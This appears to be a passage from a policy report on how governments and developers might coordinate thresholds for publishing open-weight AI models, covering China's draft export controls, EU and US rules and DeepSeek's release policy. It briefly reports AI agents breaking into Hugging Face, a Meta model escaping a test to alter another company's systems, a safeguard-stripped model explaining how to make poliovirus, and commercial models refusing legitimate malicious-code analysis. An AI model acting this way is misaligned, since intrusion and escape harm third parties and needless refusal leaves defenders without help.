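The lawyers have another, more recent reason to worry. In September 2026 plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They claim the coordination could harm paying subscribers. The accusation doesn't prove that the companies broke the law, but a company can spend a great deal defending itself even if it wins.

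### The fear of a cartel

Critics of the exemption fear that large companies would use safety as an excuse to keep out smaller rivals. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request "a ruse".

Industries have misused safety standards before. In 1980, members of the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes an American code for electrical wiring, voted on whether to approve plastic pipes for protecting wires. Steel pipe manufacturers recruited new members to attend the annual meeting and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The plastic pipes might have had real safety problems, but the steel manufacturers also had a commercial interest in blocking them. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*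 (1988), the Supreme Court refused to give one of these manufacturers immunity from the resulting antitrust claim.

A release threshold could go wrong in the same way. Companies that sell closed models could press for a threshold so low that most useful open models would exceed it, and justify it by citing the small chance of a disaster. Independent testers and a precise threshold would make this harder. Open-weight developers would also need enough influence over the test to resist this pressure.

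In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, proposed a different safeguard. Developers that claimed the antitrust protection could cooperate on safety and to prevent the copying of their models. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, giving the public a steady supply of American open models. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

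This would make the exemption much less useful to a cartel, since the companies could not use it to stop publishing altogether. But a fixed schedule would put pressure on the evaluators, who would be blamed for delays whenever a model failed. The burden would also vary a lot between companies. Meta already publishes weights and would have to change little, while OpenAI and Anthropic would have to release the weights of more capable models than they otherwise would.

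The proposal is meant to help American developers compete with Chinese ones, so it offers DeepSeek and Alibaba nothing. An agreement across all three regions could still borrow its main idea by having developers promise to publish some capable models below the threshold as well as withhold those above it. Customers would then keep many of the benefits of open weights. Developers could argue more convincingly in Brussels that consumers were getting a fair share of the benefit, and Z.ai would have less reason to fear that its competitors wanted to end open release.

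## Have governments begun to set release limits of their own?

China and the EU have begun to regulate the release of powerful models, but no government in the three regions has set a level of dangerous capability above which developers may not publish weights. China's draft Announcement No. 48 would require an export licence for the weights of its largest or highest-ranked models, but officials promise to license open-source releases automatically. The EU requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power to assess and reduce severe risks, and the European Commission can restrict a model it considers too dangerous. The United States runs a voluntary testing programme that reportedly excludes open-weight models.

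### From private meetings to a Chinese draft

Reuters reported in July 2026 that China's Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai that summer to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. It cited three unnamed people, two of whom said the talks covered open models as well as closed ones. The scope was still undecided, and the limits might apply only to future models. Officials also raised the idea of making the theft or leaking of AI technology an offence under China's national security law.

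The Chinese government had two main worries at the time. It wanted to keep valuable technology at home, and in April its planning ministry had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. It also feared that the United States might use Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, against China. A release threshold addresses a different danger, that anyone could misuse a model once its weights are public.

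Chinese legal scholars had already discussed that danger. Cheung and Wang describe a roundtable on open-source AI that the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court held in May 2026. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of restrictions there. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file paperwork. More advanced technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers would in principle withhold core technology that affects national security, or publish it only within strict limits.

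Chen does not specify what would put a model in the top tier. Another scholar, Huang Li, has proposed a more specific test. Under Huang's "negative list", developers could not publish a model if people could use it to work out how to make the components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find flaws in computer systems. This is the closest Chinese proposal to a capability threshold, but Huang does not specify how much help is too much. Read strictly, the list would bar almost any capable model, because most can find some software flaws.

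Some people in the industry see less need for a limit. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, because most people lack the computers to run them at a scale that would threaten China's security. The engineer added that the United States has enough computers but already has stronger models of its own. This argument is reasonable if the worry is a hostile state, but less convincing if it is a criminal group that rents a few machines for a week.

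### What Announcement No. 48 would cover

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its catalogue of those that Chinese exporters may not send abroad or may send only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern medicine and solar power. The government has revised the catalogue regularly since 2001. According to ChinaTalk (2026), recent additions were mostly methods for processing rare earths and making magnets and batteries, areas in which other countries depend on China.

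One of the AI entries would restrict the "core technology" of large models. This includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for training the model or running it faster. A model needs to meet only one of three tests for the restriction to apply:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 FLOP to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
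- It has reached a "global leading level", which means ranking in the world's top ten.

The compute test would not yet affect any Chinese model. According to ChinaTalk, which relied on estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, the most heavily trained Chinese models had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by 20 October, a fifth of the 10^26 threshold. President Biden used the same threshold in a 2023 executive order, and California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses it to determine which developers have to publish safety frameworks. The Chinese ministry said it had taken account of international practice.

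The parameter test matters more at present. ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Kimi K3.1 Pro joined them soon afterwards. Alibaba announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A company could avoid applying for a licence by keeping its model just under 2 trillion parameters.

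Size is also a poor guide to what a model can do to a computer network. No Z.ai model had more than 2 trillion parameters when ChinaTalk checked, yet Anthropic's researchers had found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could take full control of a target program almost as often as Mythos Preview could. The parameter test would not cover GLM-5.3, although the ranking test might.

The ranking test is the broadest and least predictable. It refers to public evaluations by "mainstream" testing organisations and large platforms, but the draft does not name any. A model could meet the test by ranking in the top ten for overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide usage, training efficiency, safety or something else. A fairly ordinary model might therefore need a licence because it ranked highly for training efficiency or safety.

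Developers would also struggle to apply the ranking test before a release, because nobody can rank a model that only its developer has used. Moonshot offers new models through its own service for a week or two before publishing the weights, which gives testers time to rank them. A developer that launched a model and published its weights on the same day would have to guess its rank. The ministry said in its published answers to questions about the draft, reprinted by IT之家, that exporters must judge for themselves whether the registration duty covers their technology.

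None of these three tests depends on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The ministry also plans to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, which would make sense if the aim were to protect China's lead over competitors. But a model that helps people make weapons is still dangerous after a better one appears. ChinaTalk likewise treats the controls on large models as mainly a way to protect intellectual property.

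Other entries are based more closely on danger. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists a proposed ban on exporting AI technology that writes malicious code, changes it to avoid detection, and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporters would need a licence for AI technology that helps find software flaws. The ministry gave the malicious-code ban as its main example of a safety measure and warned that such technology could endanger "the common security of humanity" in the hands of hostile groups.

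If officials applied the malicious-code ban to general-purpose models, it would create a real release threshold, because they could stop a developer from publishing a model that was good enough at hacking. It is unclear whether they would apply it this way. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, advises companies to consider what a system was designed for as well as what it can do. Moonshot could argue that it designed Kimi to write software and that any skill at attacking networks is a side effect.

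### Why "important data" is a separate test

The draft would also control models based on their training data. Developers could not export a model that they trained on "core data", the more sensitive of two categories of sensitive data in Chinese law, and then offered as a service. A model trained on "important data" would need a licence. China's internet regulator defines important data broadly as information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if it leaked.

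Some press reports merged this rule with the three tests. The Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, for example, described restrictions on models that were trained on important data *and* either had at least 2 trillion parameters or ranked in the top ten. On that reading, a developer could freely export a model of 3 trillion parameters as long as it had used no important data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal reads the annex as setting out separate grounds for control, and ChinaTalk also describes the three tests without any condition about data. On this second reading, the 3-trillion-parameter model would need a licence whatever its training data, and a small model trained on sensitive records might need one too.

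There are two exceptions for important data. One covers data that anyone can lawfully obtain. The other applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the total, but the developer must also take security measures, the model must not reproduce the data, and the data must not have substantially improved the model's ability to develop core technology in the relevant field. These extra conditions matter because 0.1% can be a lot of text. For a model trained on 35 trillion tokens, it would be 35 billion, if officials measured the share in tokens. Neither exception would exempt a model from the three tests for core technology.

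A foreign tester could not check this part of the draft by downloading a model, because the weights do not come with a list of the training data. This part would therefore be a poor basis for a shared threshold, even if other governments also wanted to protect sensitive data.

### Would publishing weights count as an export?

The official text excludes technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or other means. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for instance, would stay outside the controls because its weights are already public. The exclusion applies only to what the developer has published, so if DeepSeek had kept its training code private, that code could still be controlled.

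The exclusion does not cover a model's first publication, because its weights are private until then. The ministry seems to regard this first publication as an export, because its answers to questions promise "automatic licensing and other facilitation measures" for open-source AI technology, and a developer would not need a licence for something outside the controls. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet 财新网, also distinguishes past releases, which are outside the rules, from future ones, which can get automatic licences.

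The ministry says that open-source exports could go ahead essentially as soon as the exporter reports them. An English-language article in the state-run Global Times, *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, describes exports as proceeding "upon registration". The ministry has not yet explained what a developer would have to submit or whether officials could ever refuse. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to treat these promises as exemptions that already apply.

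Automatic licences would presumably cover only restricted technology, since exporters cannot get a licence for anything on the prohibited list. A developer whose model fell under the malicious-code ban therefore could not rely on the promise about open source.

The ministry would treat the same restricted model very differently depending on how foreign customers received it:

| How people abroad get the model | Treatment under the draft and the ministry's answers |
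|---|---|
| Through an app, website or API | Outside the controls on large models |
| As a lightweight version on their own devices | Outside the controls on large models |
| From the Chinese developer's own cloud abroad | An export, but can get an automatic licence |
| As weights for private use on their own servers | An export that needs a licence |
| As newly published weights | Automatic licence promised |
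| As weights that were already public | Outside the controls |

This is almost the reverse of a safety rule. Alibaba would need an ordinary export licence to license an unpublished model of 2.4 trillion parameters to one bank in Singapore, which would run it on its own servers. If Alibaba instead published the same weights for anyone to download, it could expect a licence automatically, even though it would have far less control over how people used them. The difference reflects Beijing's wish to promote open-source AI, but it does little to restrict access to dangerous models.

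The licensing system could still become more useful, because it would give the ministry notice of a release while the weights were still private. The ministry could then keep automatic licensing for most open models but require those with strong hacking or biological capabilities to pass a test first. Chen's second tier would work in much the same way. The ministry's published answers do not include such a condition.

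### What has happened since October

One part of Announcement No. 48 took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register with the ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and must also register exports already under way. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add other cases. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision in which the government required registration while still consulting on the draft.

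The text does not list publishing weights among these cases. But an open licence lets people abroad use Chinese technology, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal cite licensing model weights as an example of an export that companies must register. The form also has a space for exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases, according to ChinaTalk.

Developers seem to have taken the cautious view. On 22 October a social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and licensing abroad, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The report did not name the models or specify which company had done what. If one of the models was DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017, whose weights came out on 17 October, registration took a day at most. That would fit the ministry's promise of quick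 approval but leave little time to test a model.

DeepSeek registered even though it had no model above 2 trillion parameters. It may have thought that one of its models ranked in a top ten somewhere, or it may have registered to be safe. The interim rule evidently did not stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is above the parameter threshold, on 4 November.

The comment period on the draft ended on 15 November. Alibaba launched the closed Qwen4-Max the next day, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the draft influenced it. ChinaTalk pointed out that the draft gives companies a reason to publish quickly, because weights published before the final rules take effect should stay outside the controls.

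The government does not appear to have adopted the revised catalogue by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), which the Legal 500 site posted on 3 December, still described it as a proposal, though the law firm may have written the article some weeks earlier. In an article of 20 November, Akin described the scope of the controls, and of the activities that companies must register, as unsettled. Companies still have to register, even though the rule's limits are partly unclear.

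### The American rule that exempted published weights

The United States came close to controlling weights before China did. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models anywhere in the world. It defined these as models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. The rule did not apply to published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so each advance in open models would have exempted more closed ones.

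The exemption was sensible for a rule about theft and foreign sales, because a government gains nothing by guarding a file that anyone can download. But it meant that a developer could escape the rule by publishing a model's weights, which would be worse for safety the more capable the model was. The US government never had to face this problem. Two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework, and it did so formally in a rule of 16 November 2026 which noted that the framework had "never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

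The November rule controls chips instead of weights. It requires a licence for chips that a data centre anywhere will use to give Chinese companies, among others, remote access to more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. At a realistic rate of 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, 750 of these chips would take about two years to perform the 2 × 10^25 FLOP used for China's most heavily trained models. A rule like this could slow the training of large Chinese models, but it gives Washington no say over whether developers publish the weights of models they have trained.

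The US government has shown how quickly it can restrict a closed model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not immediately check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. The government lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, but Mythos remained available only to selected American organisations.

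In that case the Commerce Department treated the use of a hosted model as an export, but China's draft does not. Because the two governments define the export of a model differently, an agreement between them would need its own definition of release.

The order to Anthropic worked because the company controlled the computers that ran the models. No developer has that control once its weights are public. It is not settled whether the department could use a similar order to stop Meta or OpenAI from publishing weights, because American export rules generally do not apply to technology and software that their owners have made public. Cheung and Wang's August 2026 claim that Washington had no legal tool for controlling weights holds for weights that are already public, but the order to Anthropic suggests that it was too strong for closed models. Chinese legal scholars observe that American regulators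 cannot stop Chinese models on Hugging Face from spreading around the world.

### Voluntary tests and a cap at the Chinese level

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 creating a voluntary programme for companies to submit their most advanced models for government review. On 4 August White House officials told American AI companies that the programme would not cover their Chinese rivals' open-weight models, according to *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times based on unnamed sources. The officials had not published the programme's framework and might never do so.

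The report describes an exemption for open-weight models in general, not only Chinese ones, so American open models may be exempt too. If so, the programme leaves out the models that most need testing before release.

Exempting Chinese developers is easier to understand, because they were unlikely to volunteer their unreleased models anyway. Sean Cairncross, the White House's cyber director, also argued that rigid rules would be out of date within 48 hours of adoption and would stifle innovation. He exaggerated the speed, but fixed tests for AI models do go out of date quickly.

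Other officials in Washington wanted limits on open-weight models, and technology leaders including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, objected. By July 2026, according to Cheung and Wang, the proposals being discussed in Washington included labels showing a model's origin and a ban on open-weight models from certain countries. Either could reduce American companies' use of Chinese models, but neither would make a dangerous American model safer to publish or stop people elsewhere from downloading a Chinese one.

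Another idea, reported by The Washington Post on 13 July, was to cap American open-weight releases at the level of Chinese ones. The threshold would be based on marginal risk. American developers could match what was already free to download but not exceed it, so their releases would add relatively little danger.

The cap would rise whenever a Chinese company published a better model, even if no American official had decided that the new level was safe. Two weeks after the Post's report, Moonshot published Kimi K3, which raised the best open-weight score on ExploitBench, the browser-attack test, from 24% to 32%. A cap based on that test would have risen by a third.

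The cap would therefore restrain American developers, while Chinese developers would be free to decide how high it went. It would also prevent any American open model from being better than the best Chinese one, which would be hard to reconcile with the administration's hope that American open models become the world standard. Officials would also need to agree on how good the Chinese models are, and the answer depends heavily on which test they use.

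### Europe's rules for heavily trained models

The EU has gone further than either the United States or China in making safety duties legally binding. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore carries systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will, but can argue that the model does not carry systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as carrying systemic risk, based on factors such as its parameter count, its test results and how many businesses use it.

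A developer can still release the weights of a model that crosses 10^25, but it must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. If the Commission has serious concerns about a model, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

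Open-source models get a limited exemption. Their developers do not have to provide some of the technical documentation that the Act requires for other models, and those based outside the EU do not need to appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

Many "open" models would not qualify for the exemption anyway. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines require a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely, and rule out licences that make some commercial users obtain separate permission. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to obtain such permission, so K3 does not qualify, even though anyone can download it.

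The Act applies to foreign developers that make a model available in the EU, even free of charge, so DeepSeek and Meta have the same duties as Mistral. Those duties are harder to enforce against some developers than others. A fine would worry Google, which has large European sales, more than a Chinese start-up with no office or bank account in Europe. A developer could also exclude Europeans in its licence, as Meta did with some of its Llama models, but that would do little to stop a malicious user from downloading the weights through a server elsewhere. To keep a dangerous open-weight model off the internet, the Commission would have to act between the developer's notification and the release, since a recall would not reach copies already downloaded.

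### What the Code of Practice adds

The AI Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers four severe risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

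A signatory must define levels of risk for each of these in advance, explain which levels it would accept, and test its models against them. It may release a model only if it judges the risk acceptable after safeguards, with a margin for error. If the risk is too high, it must take further measures, which could include withholding the model. In most cases it must also let independent outsiders evaluate the model. Like the Seoul commitments, these rules are a weak basis for a shared threshold because each company sets its own levels. But signatories must submit their frameworks and test reports to the EU's AI Office, which can compare them and question a company whose levels look too lenient.

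Of the eleven developers, Google, OpenAI and Mistral were on the Commission's list of signatories in August 2025. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Nvidia and the six Chinese developers were not on the list. Signing is voluntary, but any of them that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

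Among American developers, Meta's absence from the signatories matters most for open weights, since it published the strongest American open model in October 2026. Mistral has not published a safety framework, but its signature means that if one of its models crosses the compute threshold, it will have to write down what risks it would accept and give the document to the AI Office.

### One model under three sets of rules

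A single model can be large by one government's measure and ordinary by another's. Take a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active at each step. These are the figures in the name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Suppose that its developer trained it on 35 trillion tokens, which is an assumption and not a number from Alibaba. By the rule of thumb for training compute, the total is:

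6 × 95 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

This training compute is twice the EU's threshold, so the developer would have to assess and reduce systemic risks before offering the model in Europe. It is a fifth of the 10^26 FLOP in China's compute test, but the model would need a Chinese export licence because it has more than 2 trillion parameters. The rescinded American rule would not have covered it even if the model were closed.

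The model gets different results on the two Chinese tests because only 4% of its 2.4 trillion parameters are active at each step. If all of them were active, the same training would take about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the model would fail both tests. With 4% active, the developer would need to train it on about 175 trillion tokens, five times the assumed number, to reach 10^26 FLOP.

The same formula gives the amount of training data at which other open models would cross each compute threshold:

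| Model | Active parameters | Tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP | Tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP | At least 2 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 104 billion | 16 trillion | 160 trillion | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 95 billion | 18 trillion | 175 trillion | Yes |
| Mistral Large 4 | 52 billion | 32 trillion | 321 trillion | No |
| Muse Spark Open | 42 billion | 40 trillion | 397 trillion | No |

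These are rough estimates, and later rounds of training would add to the compute. If all four developers had used 35 trillion tokens, Mistral Large 4 would be just above the EU threshold and Muse Spark Open just below it. A difference of a few trillion tokens could therefore determine whether Meta or Mistral had to meet the EU's strictest duties, though it would hardly change the danger of publishing either model.

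A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would be the easiest to present as common ground, because it appears in China's draft, California's law and the rule Washington dropped. It would probably let developers publish all four of these models. The EU's threshold of 10^25 would cover at least the two largest on any plausible amount of training data, but it would be very strict as a ban on publication, since the EU chose it to decide which models need closer attention. Governments in all three regions could use it for that purpose, then base the decision about publication on tests of what each model can do.

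## Must governments do the coordinating?

Governments would have to do at least part of the coordinating. Developers can write a common test and start using it before any law requires them to. DeepSeek moved in that direction in December 2026 by publishing its conditions for releasing weights. But only a government can stop a developer from releasing weights if it never joined an agreement, or if it changes its mind when a valuable model fails the test. The American and Chinese governments started a new dialogue on AI in 2026, but the agreements they have announced concern accidents and military decisions, not open weights.

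### What only governments can do

A law can bind companies that have made no voluntary promises, and four of the eleven developers have not signed the Seoul commitments. A law can also protect developers from competition claims if they withhold weights together. Governments could make up for some of what a developer loses by withholding, for example with computing time or public contracts. At present the US and Chinese governments both encourage their developers to publish weights, so a company that withheld its best model would go against its government's advice and bear the losses itself.

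MacCarthy argues that safety reviews will be ineffective unless governments also ban the models that fail them. The usual objection is that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. He replies that people mostly get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face, or use them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and an American ban could reach all of these. A banned model would still be available on the dark web, but few ordinary businesses would look for it there.

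He is probably right that a ban would greatly reduce the number of users. But a release threshold is meant mainly to stop the few people who want help with a weapon, and they are the least likely to be deterred because a download is illegal. To keep the model from them, a government has to act before publication, and for a model made in Hangzhou that has to be the Chinese government.

MacCarthy accepts that this requires cooperation with China, and thinks it feasible where the common interest is clear, narrow and technical. He points out that the US and China already work together against child pornography networks and online scam centres. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because both countries treat those activities as crimes but see publishing a capable model as an achievement.

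### What developers can do first

Developers know things about their models that officials would take months to learn. For example, the software around a model can turn a chatbot into an agent that runs programs and changes files by itself. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) cites Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, as saying that safety increasingly depends on the whole system, meaning the model and the software around it. A legal threshold based only on the model could miss an ability that appears once someone adds the right software. The engineers who build such software are better placed than officials to test for it.

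Companies can also act faster. China's Ministry of Commerce had still not finished Announcement No. 48 by early December, five months after Reuters reported its meetings with developers. On 3 December the Chinese press reported that DeepSeek had published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describes three levels:

| Level | How capable the model is | Conditions for publishing its weights |
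|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | None beyond the assessment itself |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Analysis against red lines, strict safeguards, explicit approval and tests without guardrails; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Analysis against red lines; no publication unless DeepSeek documents an adequate safety margin |

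The safety margin is the distance between DeepSeek's red lines and the risk that remains after safeguards. If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not release the model, according to 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. The Chinese safety commitments that DeepSeek signed in 2024 did not include this promise.

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice covers almost the same four. A Chinese developer and a European regulator arrived at similar lists without a treaty, which is good evidence that matching policies can come before one.

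The levels are a weaker basis for a shared threshold, because two of them depend on what other companies have published. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 70 on some combined measure and the strongest closed model scores 90. A new DeepSeek model that scores 75 is at L2. If Moonshot then publishes the weights of a model that scores 80, the DeepSeek model drops to L1 and no longer needs the analysis against red lines, although it is as dangerous as before.

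DeepSeek also judges its own compliance. 程 reports that an ethics committee oversees the policy, with at least seven members from the company's own management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The company records the safety margin internally, where a competitor could not check it. It has paid for one outside assessment, of a version of V4-Pro, which Concordia AI published on 25 November. By then DeepSeek had replaced V4-Pro on its own service.

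### Four versions of a coordinated pause

Developers acting separately may still not tell each other what they find. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed a way for them to respond together. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work, and the other developers would pause related work once notified. They would then analyse the capability, put precautions in place, and resume only when they met agreed safety thresholds.

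The proposal concerns research and development in general, but its four versions can also describe ways to withhold weights:

| Version | What makes developers pause | What it would mean for open weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Each developer follows its own published rule, as DeepSeek says it will | Rivals need not follow |
| Contractual | An agreement among the developers | Each promises the others to withhold a model that fails | Competition law; companies outside the agreement |
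| Auditor-run | An agreement, with one auditor testing everyone's models | The same tester decides whether each model fails | Finding an auditor that American and Chinese developers would both trust |
| Legally required | Law | A government forbids publication of a model that fails | Has little effect abroad unless other governments do the same |

The Seoul commitments suggest how a voluntary agreement would work. They relied on public pressure, but Mistral and the Chinese signatories still did not publish the frameworks they had promised.

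A shared release threshold would restrict developers less than Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which one failed test can make every developer pause. The threshold would block only the release of the model that failed. If an unreleased Moonshot model gave novices real help with a biological weapon, a coordinated pause would require Meta to stop related work too, whereas a release threshold would let Meta continue and publish its next model if that model passed. Meta would still want to know about Moonshot's result so that it could check its own models for the same ability.

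The auditor-run version is the best way to give that warning, because the auditor could tell the other ten developers what ability it had found without naming Moonshot. In the contractual version, Moonshot would have to tell its competitors directly. Alaga and Schuett thought their scheme was promising but saw antitrust law as a major obstacle. Using an auditor would make that obstacle smaller but not remove it, since the developers would still have agreed among themselves to act on the result.

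A private auditor could not stop Moonshot from publishing a model's weights over the auditor's objections. A legally required audit could, but someone would first have to write a test that works. A government could let developers and their auditor try the test for a year, then make it compulsory.

### Anthropic's statement and the industry letter

American companies disagree about how far governments should regulate open models. In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies signed a letter supporting open weights, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business.

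In a statement that month, Anthropic replied that it had never advocated one. It called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and argued that a ban on business use would miss the real danger, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It wants compulsory tests before release for cyber risks, biological risks and risks from poor alignment, meaning that a model doesn't do what its developers intend. The tests would apply to every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, wherever it was made. Weaker models, including those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

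Anthropic adds that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. It thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, since preventing them is in China's interest too. But in the same statement, Anthropic calls for an end to sales of powerful chips to China and describes the Chinese Communist Party as the most capable of the authoritarian threats it fears. Beijing would have to accept a testing scheme from people who openly want to keep China behind. Rivals sometimes make agreements on those terms, but negotiating testing and chip exports separately would help. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that holding separate meetings about chip exports might improve the atmosphere for talks on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

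According to Anthropic, the industry letter argued that open weights give more people access to the AI economy, strengthen competition and give customers more control. Anthropic agrees with much of this but disputes the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

The evidence on whether open weights help defenders or attackers more depends on the danger. Hall reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the platform investigated with a Chinese open-weight model because the American commercial models it tried first had refused to analyse some of the malicious code. This supports the letter's case for open weights. In biology, Anthropic fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defences would take years even in the best case.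 A software company can release a fix overnight, but vaccinating a population takes much longer. A first threshold limited to biological weapons would therefore leave most of the letter's case intact.

Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and open ones take some of its customers. MacCarthy reports that Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association led the industry's campaign for open models, and Nvidia sells chips to people who run them. He agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but he thinks the campaign went too far because it seems to have helped win open models an exemption from the government's safety reviews.

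MacCarthy gives Meta as an example. Its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet from a badly configured cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. When he wrote in August, Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version. He saw no sense in reviewing the first model and exempting the second just because Meta would distribute it differently.

### What might lead Beijing to restrict releases

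The Chinese government can already stop its companies from publishing weights, so the harder question is what would make it want to. In a speech in July, Xi Jinping encouraged open source, but his next point called for greater awareness of risk, and he ended by urging better protection against loss of control. Webster thinks many people misread the speech as unlimited support for open models, and he concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against risk. He expects officials to restrict open releases only when security risks that they cannot reduce outweigh the benefits to China's economy and reputation.

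He doubts that political dissent will be the trigger. Chinese internet users must pass several identity checks before they can reach a large audience, and the machines needed to run the most capable models at full capacity can cost millions of dollars. Cyberattacks seem a more likely trigger. An open model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos could put important Chinese systems at risk, and if people blamed a Chinese model for a disaster, the country's reputation might suffer as it did in the recriminations over Covid.

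Even so, Webster thinks the threshold could be higher than outsiders expect. China was already vulnerable to hackers working for the United States and other governments. Attackers need skill and computing power as well as a good model, so officials would have to believe that some group already had both, wanted to attack China, and lacked only a better model to download.

A biological scare could be more persuasive. Webster suggests that a proof of concept, preferably in a laboratory, might capture leaders' attention. According to MacCarthy, a researcher at the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. Such an answer would not be enough, because it doesn't show that the instructions would work. Even after a real scare, Beijing might tell developers to remove dangerous material from their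 training data and let them keep publishing weights.

Chinese officials can wait because their developers are behind. Several Chinese experts told Webster that if AI creates an unexpected danger, the Americans will probably encounter it first. Officials may believe that a lag of about six months gives them time to block the next releases, or to see which safeguards work in the United States and keep publishing weights with those safeguards.

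This is a reasonable bet, but six months is not long. Beijing has already spent almost that long on an export rule that it still hasn't finished, although it could move faster by telephoning six companies. Beijing also might not find out about the danger. If an American developer discovers that its closed model can help make a pathogen, it can restrict the model quietly, and no one in China would notice. The first visible harm might then come from an open model with the same ability, after people had downloaded it.

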